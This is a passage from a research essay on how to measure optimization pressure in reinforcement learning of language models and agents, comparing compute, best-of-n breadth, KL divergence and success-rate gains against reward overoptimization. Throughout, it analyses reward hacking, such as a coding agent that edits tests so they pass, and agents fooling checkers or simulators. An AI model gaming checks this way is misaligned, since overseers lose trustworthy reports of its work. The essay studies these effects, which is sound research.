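- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain.
- B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Their largest run on an 8-billion-parameter model gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. With that B, the model makes half of its gain by C_mid, 76% by twice C_mid and 98% by ten times C_mid. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the irregular first 1,500, and the curve closely predicted the next 50,000.

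The constants depend on the training recipe as well as the model. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A scheduling method that reduced idle time made the curve steeper but barely changed the ceiling. Allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so shorter responses gave better results on a small compute budget and longer ones on a large budget. Khatri and colleagues mostly studied mathematics problems with single replies and left multi-turn agents to future work.

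Many runs end long before the curve flattens. For these, some researchers use a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin log(C/C_ref)

Here B_lin is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line crosses the initial success rate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that both laws are good approximations over a limited range in a simplified model of training. The paper also tested the laws on two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. On problems from the AIME 2024 math competition, each doubling of compute raised the success rate by about 3.9 percentage points when the model trained on math alone, and by 6.6 when it trained on math and code.

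Both laws were fitted through step 200, and training then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed close to the straight line of the log-linear law. The mixed run levelled off, so the log-linear law overestimated its scores by a growing margin. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics.

The fitted ceiling can also depend on the unit of measurement. A sigmoid fitted to the mixed run's scores on one coding benchmark gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the scores were plotted against GPU-hours and 38.0% when they were plotted against training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating such values as real long-run limits.

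Both laws describe success on the reward used in training, or on similar tests, and neither includes gold reward. Khatri and colleagues fitted theirs to results on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with answers checked automatically. The measured success rate would rise whether a model learned to solve the problems or to fool the checker. Finding the peak of an overoptimization curve would require measuring gold reward separately at each level of compute.

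### Equal compute, unequal pressure

Two runs can use the same compute and exert very different pressure, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. If the policy succeeds with probability p and makes N attempts at a task, *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives the average number of attempts that contribute to the update as

N[1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N].

Suppose two runs train the same model on different tasks. Each run makes 10,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens, in groups of eight.

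| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30% | 0.1% |
| Tokens generated | 200 million | 200 million |
| Groups | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Groups with both successes and failures | 1,178 | 10 |
| Tokens in those groups | 188 million | 1.6 million |

Run B uses 99% of its compute on groups in which every attempt fails, so its policy hardly changes, while almost every group in run A updates the policy. The success rates would change during training, but run B has so few useful groups that it would take a long time to catch up. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which even 512 attempts at a problem almost never produce a success and training stalls.

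Further training on a task also uses compute without adding pressure once every attempt gets full reward. This happens, for example, when a policy exploits a flaw in every attempt.

Zhai and Wang sampled 100 groups of eight attempts from ALFWorld and found that every attempt failed in 25 groups and every attempt succeeded in 14. They then tried stopping a group after ten turns if its attempts had taken nearly identical actions. This cut training time by 10.7% and raised success on unseen tasks by 2.5 percentage points, so less compute produced at least as much learning.

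Other recipes use extra compute to avoid uninformative groups, generating attempts until they have a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. Gao, Zhao and colleagues saw one run produce up to 5.7 times the specified number of attempts for a single step. Counting only the compute used on mixed groups would correct for this waste, but a 20,000-token attempt would still count a hundred times as much as a 200-token one.

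### Measuring achievement in units of compute

Hilton and colleagues used compute to measure what a policy has achieved, because average reward can rise unevenly even when learning is steady. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. Reaching an average score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

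*Intrinsic performance* replaces average reward with an amount of compute. Measuring it requires a family of models of different sizes, all trained in the same way. A policy's intrinsic performance is the least compute any model in the family needs to reach the same average reward, with results averaged over repeated runs. If a run uses 1,000 units of compute to reach an average reward that the most efficient model in the family reaches with 300, its policy has an intrinsic performance of 300.

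On this scale, the learning curves followed a regular law:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The N term is large when the model is too small, the E term is large when it has had too few interactions, and either can limit performance.

The team also studied longer task horizons, using a toy task in which a network labels handwritten digits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The digits are independent, so no answer affects what comes next. The researchers changed only the horizon h, which sets how far ahead rewards count toward an answer's credit. At h = 1, each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, it also gets credit for many later rewards that it didn't affect, which adds noise.

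The theory predicts that the number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon h. The results at 99% accuracy followed this prediction closely, except at short horizons. Changing the horizon mostly multiplied the compute needed and left the exponent of the scaling law about the same. The experiment leaves out exploration and the effects of earlier actions on later situations, both of which matter for real agents.

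This makes it hard to compare tasks of different lengths. Suppose a network needs 1 million interactions, plus 100,000 for each unit of horizon, to reach 99% accuracy on the digits. It then needs 1.1 million interactions at h = 1 and 26.6 million at h = 256. Intrinsic performance is defined within a family of models trained in the same way, so the same accuracy on the same digits would score about 24 times as high in the long-horizon family. The differences between real environments are larger. Hilton and colleagues estimate that compute-efficient training of a model of a given size takes about 2,000 times as long on the video game Dota 2 as on the digits at h = 1.

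### An Elo score instead

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) points out that intrinsic performance can't be used to predict how well a larger run will perform. Intrinsic performance equals compute by definition for the most efficient runs, so a forecast that ten times the compute will give ten times the intrinsic performance contains no information.

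The Google DeepMind team instead rated agents with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. They tested the agents on the same 1,024 game levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won, and a tie counted as half a win. They converted the win rates into ratings and set a random policy's rating to zero.

For every tenfold increase in compute, the best rating at each budget rose by 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, a survival game. An agent with ten times the compute would therefore win about 80% of comparisons in StarPilot and 78% in Craftax. Ratings extrapolated to ten times the largest budget used for fitting were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in win rate. At a hundred times that budget, the error was about 11 percentage points, and the agents fell short of the prediction in both games. Average score was much harder to extrapolate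 than rating.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which studies the compute that agents use after training, shows how Elo relates to best-of-n. If a policy makes eleven independent attempts and no scores tie, the best of the first ten beats the eleventh with probability 10/11, which corresponds to exactly 400 Elo points whatever the distribution of scores. A trained policy rated 400 points above its initial policy would therefore beat the initial policy as often as the best of ten attempts by the initial policy would. The exact rule fails for pass-or-fail rewards, because many attempts tie.

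Elo also doesn't account for the margin of victory, so an agent that finds an exploit worth a million points gets the same credit for a win as one that scores a single extra point. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are relative to a closed group of agents and have no direct meaning for the task. A rating of 1,000 in StarPilot therefore can't be compared with 1,000 in Craftax. They also doubt that one scaling law fits every environment. In Craftax, a larger network was ahead at one budget, behind at three times that budget and ahead again at ten times. They think this happened because agents stopped fighting enemies as they learned to enter a dungeon, which freed some of the smaller network's capacity.

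### An earlier study of optimization power

None of these scaling studies compared proxy and gold reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) had already done so for agents in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose, and in the Atari game Riverraid. The paper defined *optimization power* as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search, and varied it through network size, training length, action precision and observation quality.

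"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tested nine flawed proxies, mainly by varying the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five cases, true reward fell as the networks grew, typically while proxy reward rose. In four of the five, true reward dropped abruptly at some size. In one traffic simulation, for example, smaller networks merged onto a motorway, while larger ones blocked the on-ramp, the same exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues later saw. Such sudden drops make it risky to extrapolate from smaller models, whichever measure of optimization pressure is used.

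Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, then true reward fell. But in the traffic simulator, proxy reward stayed about the same as actions became more precise, while true reward fell. Intrinsic performance calculated from proxy reward would therefore be nearly the same for these policies within one family, even though some earned less true reward.

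### Compute on the four tests

Raw compute isn't comparable between optimization methods, because changes in numerical precision, scheduling or the handling of uninformative groups alter how much a run learns from the same budget. Intrinsic performance is more comparable, since it can be computed for any policy, including one that uses best-of-n. But it gives equal values to policies with equal proxy reward, as do simpler measures based on the gain in success rate.

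Suppose hacking takes over after 25,000 attempts on two tasks, one with 200-token answers and one with 20,000-token agent runs. Measured in episodes, both tasks withstand the same pressure, but measured in compute, the long task appears to withstand about a hundred times as much. Intrinsic performance and Elo don't solve this, because intrinsic performance needs a separate family of models for each task and Elo needs a separate group of agents.

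A measure of optimization pressure should not depend on the gold reward it will be compared with. Raw compute uses neither proxy reward nor gold reward. Intrinsic performance and Elo can be calculated from proxy reward alone, so a later fall in gold reward would still be a real finding. If researchers calculated them from gold reward, a fall in gold reward would also lower the measured pressure.

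Developers routinely record a training run's GPU-hours, though outsiders rarely see the figures. Measuring intrinsic performance takes far more compute. For StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues trained networks from a sixty-fourth to eight times the standard size, with three runs of 200 million interactions at each size. Repeating a large language model's training at several sizes just to measure optimization pressure would rarely be worth the compute. Elo requires less, since a team could rate the saved checkpoints of a single run by testing them on the same tasks, although adding new checkpoints could shift the earlier ratings.

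## Can the breadth of search serve as the measure?

The simplest way to push harder on a proxy reward without training is to widen a best-of-n search, in which a selector keeps the best of n complete attempts. *Search breadth* is n, and each attempt counts once regardless of its length.

The KL divergence from selection also does not depend on length, because the selector compares attempts only by their scores. Best-of-100 moves the distribution of whole trajectories by at most 3.6 nats. By comparison, the even drift of 0.01 nats per token considered earlier adds up to 200 nats over a 20,000-token attempt.

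### From attempts to nats

The earlier derivation of the best-of-n formula ranked attempts on a scale u from 0 to 1 and used the average of log u without proof. The proof is short if no two attempts tie.

For a single attempt, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The highest-ranked attempt has the smallest −log u, and the smallest of n independent exponential variables with mean 1 has mean 1/n. So its log u averages −1/n, and the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

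Mroueh also uses exponential variables and gives matching formulas for other divergences. The chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and the forward KL is n − 1 − log n.

| n | KL (nats) | Square root of KL | χ² | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 49 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 499 | 992 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 29,999 | 59,988 |

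Increasing the number of attempts from 1,000 to 60,000, where Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve ended, less than doubles the KL but multiplies χ² and forward KL by 60. The searches rank in the same order in every column, so the choice of measure changes the shape of an overoptimization curve but not the order of its points.

### When the formula is too high

The formula is an upper bound on the true KL, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* bounds the gap between them. If every response has a different reward and none has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion, that is at most 0.002 nats. Any particular long agent trajectory is extremely improbable, so this error should be negligible for agents.

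The gap is large when the search is wide enough to find the top-scoring response many times. If that response has probability ε and n is much larger than 1/ε, the gap grows roughly as log(nε), without limit. In the paper's experiments, the formula was already loose at n = 20 for the question "What is the capital of France?", which has few plausible answers.

Ties have the same effect. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all passing trajectories share the top score, so the relevant probability is the initial success rate, which can be high even when each trajectory is improbable.

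### The ceiling for pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose the initial policy passes with probability p. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so best-of-n passes with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the selector chooses at random among the passing attempts, it changes how often the policy passes but not the distribution of passing trajectories. The trajectory KL is then exactly the two-outcome KL between q and p, which can't exceed log(1/p).

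| n | Formula | Success rate, p = 1% | True KL, p = 1% | True KL, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 9.6% | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63.4% | 2.27 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.99% | 4.60 | 3.71 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | practically 100% | 4.61 | 6.91 |

With p = 1%, a search over 60,000 attempts applies 4.6 nats of pressure, although the formula gives 10.0. The pressure practically reaches this ceiling at 1,000 attempts. The other 59,000 add none, because the selector already has passing attempts and doesn't distinguish among them. Someone who plotted gold reward against the formula would see a flat line from about 6 to 10 nats and might conclude that the agent resists overoptimization, when the actual pressure had stopped increasing.

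The stopping rule matters too. A policy that keeps trying until it passes always reaches the full log(1/p), after 1/p attempts on average. With p = 1%, it reaches 4.6 nats after an average of 100 attempts, while a fixed 100 attempts reaches only 2.3 nats.

The ceiling also disappears if the selector breaks ties by some finer score. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a selector for agents that operate graphical interfaces. A verifier judges each of N finished trajectories as a success or a failure, and the selector picks the success the verifier is most confident about. Widening the search then continues to select for whatever raises the verifier's confidence, even after every task has a passing attempt.

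### Does a wider search lower gold reward?

A pass-or-fail proxy changes the shape of the overoptimization curve. Let s be the probability that an attempt passes and a the probability that it both passes and is correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that a random choice among the passing attempts is correct with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The coding agent repairs the code honestly in 2% of attempts and edits the tests in 1%. Best-of-10 gives an honest repair 17.5% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 63.5% of the time. As n grows, the rate of honest repairs keeps rising toward two thirds, with edited tests making up the other third, so there is no hump on this task.

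The average score can again rise and then fall as attempts increase if a false pass does more harm than an open failure and tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent honestly repairs the code in 50% of attempts and never cheats. The other half are hard, and the agent never repairs the code but edits the tests in 1% of attempts. If an honest repair scores 1, an edited test −1 and a failure 0, the average score peaks at 0.46 with six attempts, falls to 0.18 with 100 and approaches zero after that. By six attempts the agent has solved nearly all the easy tasks, so further attempts mostly add cheating on the hard ones.

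Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such peaks on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used its original tests as the proxy and a stricter set as the gold standard, and drew 200 attempts per problem. When they penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. A peak at n = 6 in an average like this doesn't mean that overoptimization begins at six attempts for any particular task.

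### Choosing at every step

A search can also make choices during an attempt. In *blockwise selection*, the policy generates n continuations of a fixed length, the selector keeps the best, and the policy generates n more from there. *Tree search* can keep several branches and return to earlier ones. Each choice affects which options come next, so the effects of selection compound.

For blockwise selection, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* bounds the KL by the average number of blocks times the best-of-n formula. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this bound to chatbot replies with blocks of 16 tokens. Two candidates per block give at most 2.9 nats, and 16 candidates give at most 27.7. Choosing among finished replies would require n to be about 3 × 10^12 to reach 27.7 nats, but drafting 16 candidates for every block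 generates about as many tokens as 16 whole replies.

For agents, this brings back the dependence on length. Picking the best of four whole trajectories moves the policy by a KL of at most 0.64 nats. Picking the best of four candidate actions at each of 50 turns raises the limit to 32 nats, about the same as picking the best of 10^14 whole trajectories, even though n = 4 in both searches. The true KL may be far below the limit if the four candidates are often the same command.

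*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu et al., 2026) tested this kind of search on a simulated robot arm. Every five control steps, a model proposed up to 75 short movements, and the robot made the one that scored best in a simulator with deliberate errors. An episode lasted up to 200 control steps, or 40 choices. With 75 candidates, the KL bound is 3.3 nats for one choice and 133 for all 40.

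Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8%. In one group of tasks, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, but the difference is six episodes out of 50, and the team highlighted this group because it showed the effect. The evidence from single choices is stronger. In the runs with noisy object positions, the team accepted only movements predicted to be safe. The number of these that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Such mistakes also recurred more often within episodes as the search widened.

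The study plots its results against the number of candidates per choice, which works for comparing runs of the same task. Comparing different tasks also requires the number of choices, because a task that takes twice as long has twice as many choices with the same number of candidates for each. Describing a tree search requires still more detail, such as how many branches it keeps and how often it returns to them.

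### Expressing training as a number of attempts

Breadth describes a search, but it might also describe a trained policy, through the n at which best-of-n on the initial policy would do equally well. For a single task with a pass-or-fail reward, solving q = 1 − (1 − p)^n gives

n = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p).

Training that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% has the same effect as giving the initial policy 6.6 attempts, and training that raises it from 0.1% to 50% has the same effect as giving it 693. There is some theoretical support for comparing training to repeated attempts. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves for its own training method that one response from the trained policy can approach the expected reward of the best of K responses from the initial one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the policies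 generating the training data give good responses enough probability. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that this may not stay true, because reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes during training, while best-of-n always samples from the initial one.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured this number for an image generator trained by reinforcement learning to follow prompts accurately. Over 398 prompts, selecting from 7.5 of the initial model's images matched one image from the trained model if the selector always recognized a correct image. With a practical selector, even 32 were not enough. With the perfect selector, about four images were enough for prompts that didn't specify positions, but 32 were too few for prompts that did, such as a request for one object to the left of another.

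Averaging over tasks before calculating n makes n too small. Iyengar reports that an 8-billion-parameter model has an average single-attempt success rate of 27% on a mathematics benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Calculating from the measured rate for each problem gives only 61%, because the model almost always fails on about a third of them. Suppose training raised the model's single-attempt success rate to 61%. Applying the formula to the averages would give an n of three, but the original model needs ten attempts to reach 61%.

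### Behaviour the initial policy almost never shows

The matching number becomes enormous or undefined when the initial policy rarely produces the behaviour that training brought out. In Bhatnagar's study, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the initial model missed in 128 tries, and the initial model solved only half of these when given 1,024 tries. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared checkpoints with an early one from the same training run, and estimated that the early one would need between a million and 100 million samples to catch up. The estimate extends straight-line fits far beyond the data, so it indicates little more than that the number is impractically large.

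Matching on single attempts can also miss a change entirely. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on questions where it had to search once to learn what to search for next. With one attempt per question, the trained and initial agents did about equally well, so the matching n is about 1. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the initial agent solved 77. The difference is small, but in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that trained agents did better at every number of attempts tested, on four other benchmarks.

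In the same study, the trained agent's successful trajectories on command-line tasks had an average log-ratio of about 228 nats between the trained and initial policies. A best-of-n search with a KL that large would need an n of about 10^99. But the initial agent also completed some tasks, which would be practically impossible if it needed close to that many attempts. That number is too high because the initial agent only has to find some successful trajectory, while the 228 nats also include every change in wording and route that made no difference to success.

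### Attempts that cannot be undone

Best-of-n assumes that the losing attempts have no lasting effects. That holds for draft answers and for agents in a sandbox that resets, but an agent with real tools may send emails or delete files in every attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of deleting a production database, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of deleting it at least once, and selecting the best transcript doesn't restore it. The trained policy makes one attempt, so it and best-of-n may match on proxy reward but differ greatly in the damage they do.

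Zhu, Jin and colleagues raise a related concern about irreversible actions. When their trained and initial agents faced the same situation on a coding task, the trained agent chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases, but it was better at recovering from errors. That skill doesn't help after an irreversible action, and it takes time to use. With eight attempts and the full limit of ten turns, the trained agent solved 59.0% of the coding tasks and the initial agent solved 48.3%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained agent solved 29.2% and the initial agent solved 34.0%. The matching n therefore depends on the turn limit as well as the training.

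Best-of-n can also select for luck, which training can't do. Suppose an agent is perfect, but an unreliable server makes half its attempts fail at random. Best-of-10 passes 99.9% of the time, but no trained policy can do better than 50%.

### Breadth on the four tests

The number n is an exact measure of search over finished trajectories. Comparing it with other optimization methods requires the matching calculation, and the result depends on the selector, the task and the turn limit. Even two searches with the same average number of attempts can exert different pressure, as the example of stopping at the first pass shows.

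Breadth handles trajectory length better than trajectory KL does, as long as all selection happens at the end, but it doesn't adjust for difficulty. A hundred attempts move a policy by 2.3 nats on a task with a 1% success rate but by only 0.34 nats on one with a 0.1% success rate, so the same breadth applies different amounts of pressure on a short, easy task and a long, hard one.

A search's breadth is its number of attempts, n. Counting attempts uses neither proxy nor gold reward, so breadth is independent of the result it should explain. For a trained policy, the equivalent n is the one at which search earns the same reward, and it is independent of the result only if the match is on proxy reward. Matching on gold reward makes the measure depend on the outcome, and there may be no n that matches. For the coding agent, search produces honest repairs at most two thirds of the time, so no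 n matches a trained policy that repairs the code honestly 80% of the time.

With best-of-n, n is known without measurement. Finding the n that matches a trained policy takes many extra attempts by the initial policy on every task. If the initial policy succeeds 0.1% of the time, estimating that rate to within about 10% of its value takes around 100,000 attempts. If 128 attempts all fail, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2%, so the matching n could be anything from a few dozen to infinity.

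## Can the gain in success rate or reward serve as the measure?

A rise in a policy's proxy reward is the most direct sign that training has pushed the policy towards it. When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, the two methods looked much more alike plotted against proxy score than against KL. They suggest the proxy score as another possible measure of optimization because both methods directly optimize it.

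The curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n still don't coincide when gold score is plotted against the gain in proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger gain in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but its gold score later peaks higher. Using proxy score also separates some runs that line up when plotted against KL. Policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores at the same KL than those trained without one, but no better gold scores, so the penalized runs lie further to the right when plotted against proxy score.

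Plotting gold against proxy reward does help to show what kind of error the proxy makes. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normal with mean zero under the initial policy. Replies with proxy score x then have an average gold score of

x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is real, and the plot is a straight line with slope ½. Noise of this kind makes the line shallower but can't turn it downward. If gold reward falls, either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy has some other flaw, such as giving too high a score to replies unlike its training data.

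### What a gain in success implies about KL

For an agent with a pass-or-fail reward, the gain in proxy reward is the gain in success rate. It has an exact relation to trajectory KL. Let the initial policy π₀ pass with probability p and the trained policy π with probability q. Write π⁺ for the distribution of π's passing trajectories and π⁻ for that of its failing ones. A passing trajectory τ has probability q·π⁺(τ) under the trained policy and p·π₀⁺(τ) under the initial one, so its log-ratio is

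log(q/p) + log[π⁺(τ)/π₀⁺(τ)].

Failing trajectories work the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging over everything the trained policy does gives

trajectory KL = two-outcome KL + q · KL(π⁺ ‖ π₀⁺) + (1 − q) · KL(π⁻ ‖ π₀⁻).

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this split for forward KL, and the same steps work for reverse KL. None of the three terms can be negative, so the two-outcome KL is a lower bound on the trajectory KL. The two are equal only if training changed how often the policy passes but not the distribution of trajectories among passes or among failures.

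The bound requires the same grader, as well as the same tools, before and after training. Repairing a flaky test can raise the pass rate from 50% to 100% without any change to the policy.

The same inequality limits how far a given KL can raise a success rate. One nat can raise a rate of 40% to 100%, but it can raise a rate of 1% only to about 36%, and a rate of one in a million only to about 9.5%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that for a very rare action with initial probability δ, this limit shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/log(1/δ). If chi-squared divergence were constrained instead of KL, the limit would shrink faster, in proportion to √δ.

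### The KL that the reward did not require

The rest of the trajectory KL comes from changes in which passing and which failing trajectories the policy tends to produce. A pass-or-fail reward gives all passes the same score and all failures the same score, so in principle a policy could have earned the same reward without this extra KL. In practice, a network may be unable to pass more often without also changing its wording, so some of the extra KL may be unavoidable.

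Most of the KL divergence can come from changes other than a higher success rate. In the command-line agent that Zhu, Jin and colleagues studied, successful trajectories had an average log-ratio of about 228 nats. This average is the sum of log(q/p), where p and q are the success rates of the initial and trained agents, and the KL divergence between the two agents' distributions over successful trajectories. Even if the initial agent had succeeded in only 1% of attempts, the higher success rate would account for at most 4.6 of the 228 nats.

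The KL divergence needed to reach a given accuracy depends on the training method. On a set of chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two methods that learn from the model's own attempts with two that learn from fixed examples. The first two reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence.

This leftover KL can matter for safety. The coding agent initially repairs the code honestly in 2% of attempts and edits the tests in 1%. If training raises its pass rate from 3% to 90%, the two-outcome KL is 2.83 nats. If the agent keeps its original mix, it repairs the code in 60% of attempts and edits the tests in 30%, and the passes contribute no leftover KL. They contribute 0.99 nats if every pass is now an edited test, and 0.36 if every pass is an honest repair. An axis based on the success rate puts all three agents at the same point. That is reasonable for a measure of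 pressure, since the reward didn't favour any of them, but it can't show which one training produced.

Some of the excess also affects what the model retains. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, models trained on mathematics and then on chat forgot much of their mathematics. Penalizing shifts among correct mathematical answers reduced the forgetting. Adding a second term that resisted any fall in the total share of correct answers did not consistently reduce it further at the three model sizes tested. The paper concludes that, in this setting, forgetting comes more from shifts among correct answers than from a fall in their total share.

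### Raw gain, log-odds or KL?

Suppose one policy improves from 2% to 60% and another from 40% to 98%. Both gain 58 percentage points. For the first, the two-outcome KL is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.02) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.98) = 1.68 nats,

and for the second it is

0.98 × log(0.98/0.4) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.6) = 0.81 nats.

Another common scale is the *log-odds*, log(q/(1 − q)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

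| Change in success rate | Raw gain (points) | Log-odds gain | Two-outcome KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 60% | 58 | 4.30 | 1.68 |
| 40% to 98% | 58 | 4.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% to 2% | 1.9 | 3.01 | 0.041 |
| 98% to 99.9% | 1.9 | 3.01 | 0.016 |

The first two gains are equal in both points and log-odds, because the second is the first with success and failure swapped. Only their KL differs, and which gain has the larger KL depends on the direction. Forward KL is 0.81 nats for the first gain and 1.68 for the second, because it puts more weight on making a common failure rare, whereas reverse KL puts more weight on making a rare success common. This dependence on direction makes it hard to argue that one policy was under twice the pressure of the other.

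Log-odds has better theoretical support than I would have guessed from how rarely anyone plots it.

 

If training maximizes the success rate minus β times the trajectory KL, the best policy's log-odds of success are 1/β higher than the initial policy's, whatever the initial success rate. With β = 0.25, the log-odds increase by 4, which raises a success rate of 2% to 53%, or one of 40% to 97%.

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) gives an idealized model of how the success rate ρ on a single task changes during training. The rate of change is proportional to ρ(1 − ρ) times a weight that depends on the algorithm. With a constant weight, as in the basic algorithm REINFORCE, the log-odds of success rise at a steady rate. With GRPO's weight, the arcsine of √ρ rises steadily instead. Under either algorithm,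 going from 2% to 60% takes as many updates as going from 40% to 98%. But a policy that rarely succeeds needs about 1/ρ attempts for each success it can learn from, so under GRPO the first gain takes nearly six times as many attempts as the second.

Training algorithms already use different scales implicitly. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that REINFORCE maximizes the average success rate, a form of rejection sampling maximizes roughly its logarithm, and GRPO maximizes roughly the arcsine of its square root. A logarithm gives rare successes more weight; *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the factor as 1/q. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these scales to the plain success rate. They add that with only one question, the choice makes no difference to the objective, because every scale ranks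 policies in the same order.

The choice of scale matters when comparing different runs. In Heckel and colleagues' experiments, one model's score on arithmetic puzzles rose from 2.5% to about 80%, and a different model's score on competition-style mathematics rose from 38% to at most 56%. The first gain is 4.3 times the second in points, 6.9 times in log-odds and 37 times in two-outcome KL. Taking the square root of the KL, as on the standard axis, reduces the last ratio to 6.1.

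KL also doesn't add up over successive stages of training. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small agent to gain administrator access on Linux test machines. The agent's success rate within 20 rounds of tool use rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after supervised training, and then to 93.3% after reinforcement learning. The two-outcome KL is 0.31 nats for the first stage and 0.08 for the second, but 0.63 for both together. The gains in log-odds do add up, with 1.71 from the first stage and 1.30 from the second making a total of 3.01.

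### Where the success rate stops being informative

A success rate can't rise above 100%, so the two-outcome KL can't rise above log(1/p), where p is the success rate before training. The same limit applies to best-of-n under a pass-or-fail reward. Normann and colleagues ran their final agent ten times on each of 12 scenarios, and all eight failures came from one scenario. The agent succeeded in every run of the other eleven, so further training could not have raised its measured success rate on them.

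Once every attempt passes, the success rate stays flat. This is correct in one respect, because the proxy exerts no more pressure, but the policy may still change. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a KL penalty, the objective depends only on expected reward and not on the initial model. A coding agent that always repairs the code therefore earns the same expected reward as one that always edits the tests, and a bonus for speed or training on other tasks could move the agent from repairing code to editing tests. Gold reward would then fall while the success rate stayed at 100%, producing a vertical line on a plot of gold reward against success rate. With a KL penalty, the success rate may level off before 100%. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that under GRPO the success rate converges to a fixed point above its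 initial value, and that this point depends on the initial value and the strength of the penalty.

Rewards that are not pass-or-fail have no common unit. Gao and colleagues had to shift every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescale the proxies against labels from the gold model. To compare gains across environments, one could divide each gain by the standard deviation of the reward under the initial policy, or choose a threshold and count scores above it as successes. Thresholds lose information, though. If scores follow a normal distribution and training raises them all by one standard deviation, the KL between the new and old scores is 0.5 nats. With the threshold at the initial average, success rises from 50% to 84%, and the KL computed from success and failure alone is 0.26 nats. With the threshold two standard deviations higher, success rises from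 2.3% to 16%, and that KL is 0.18 nats.

Averaging over tasks can hide even more of the change. If success rises from 10% to 90% on one task and falls from 90% to 10% on another, the average stays the same, although the two-outcome KL is 1.76 nats on each.

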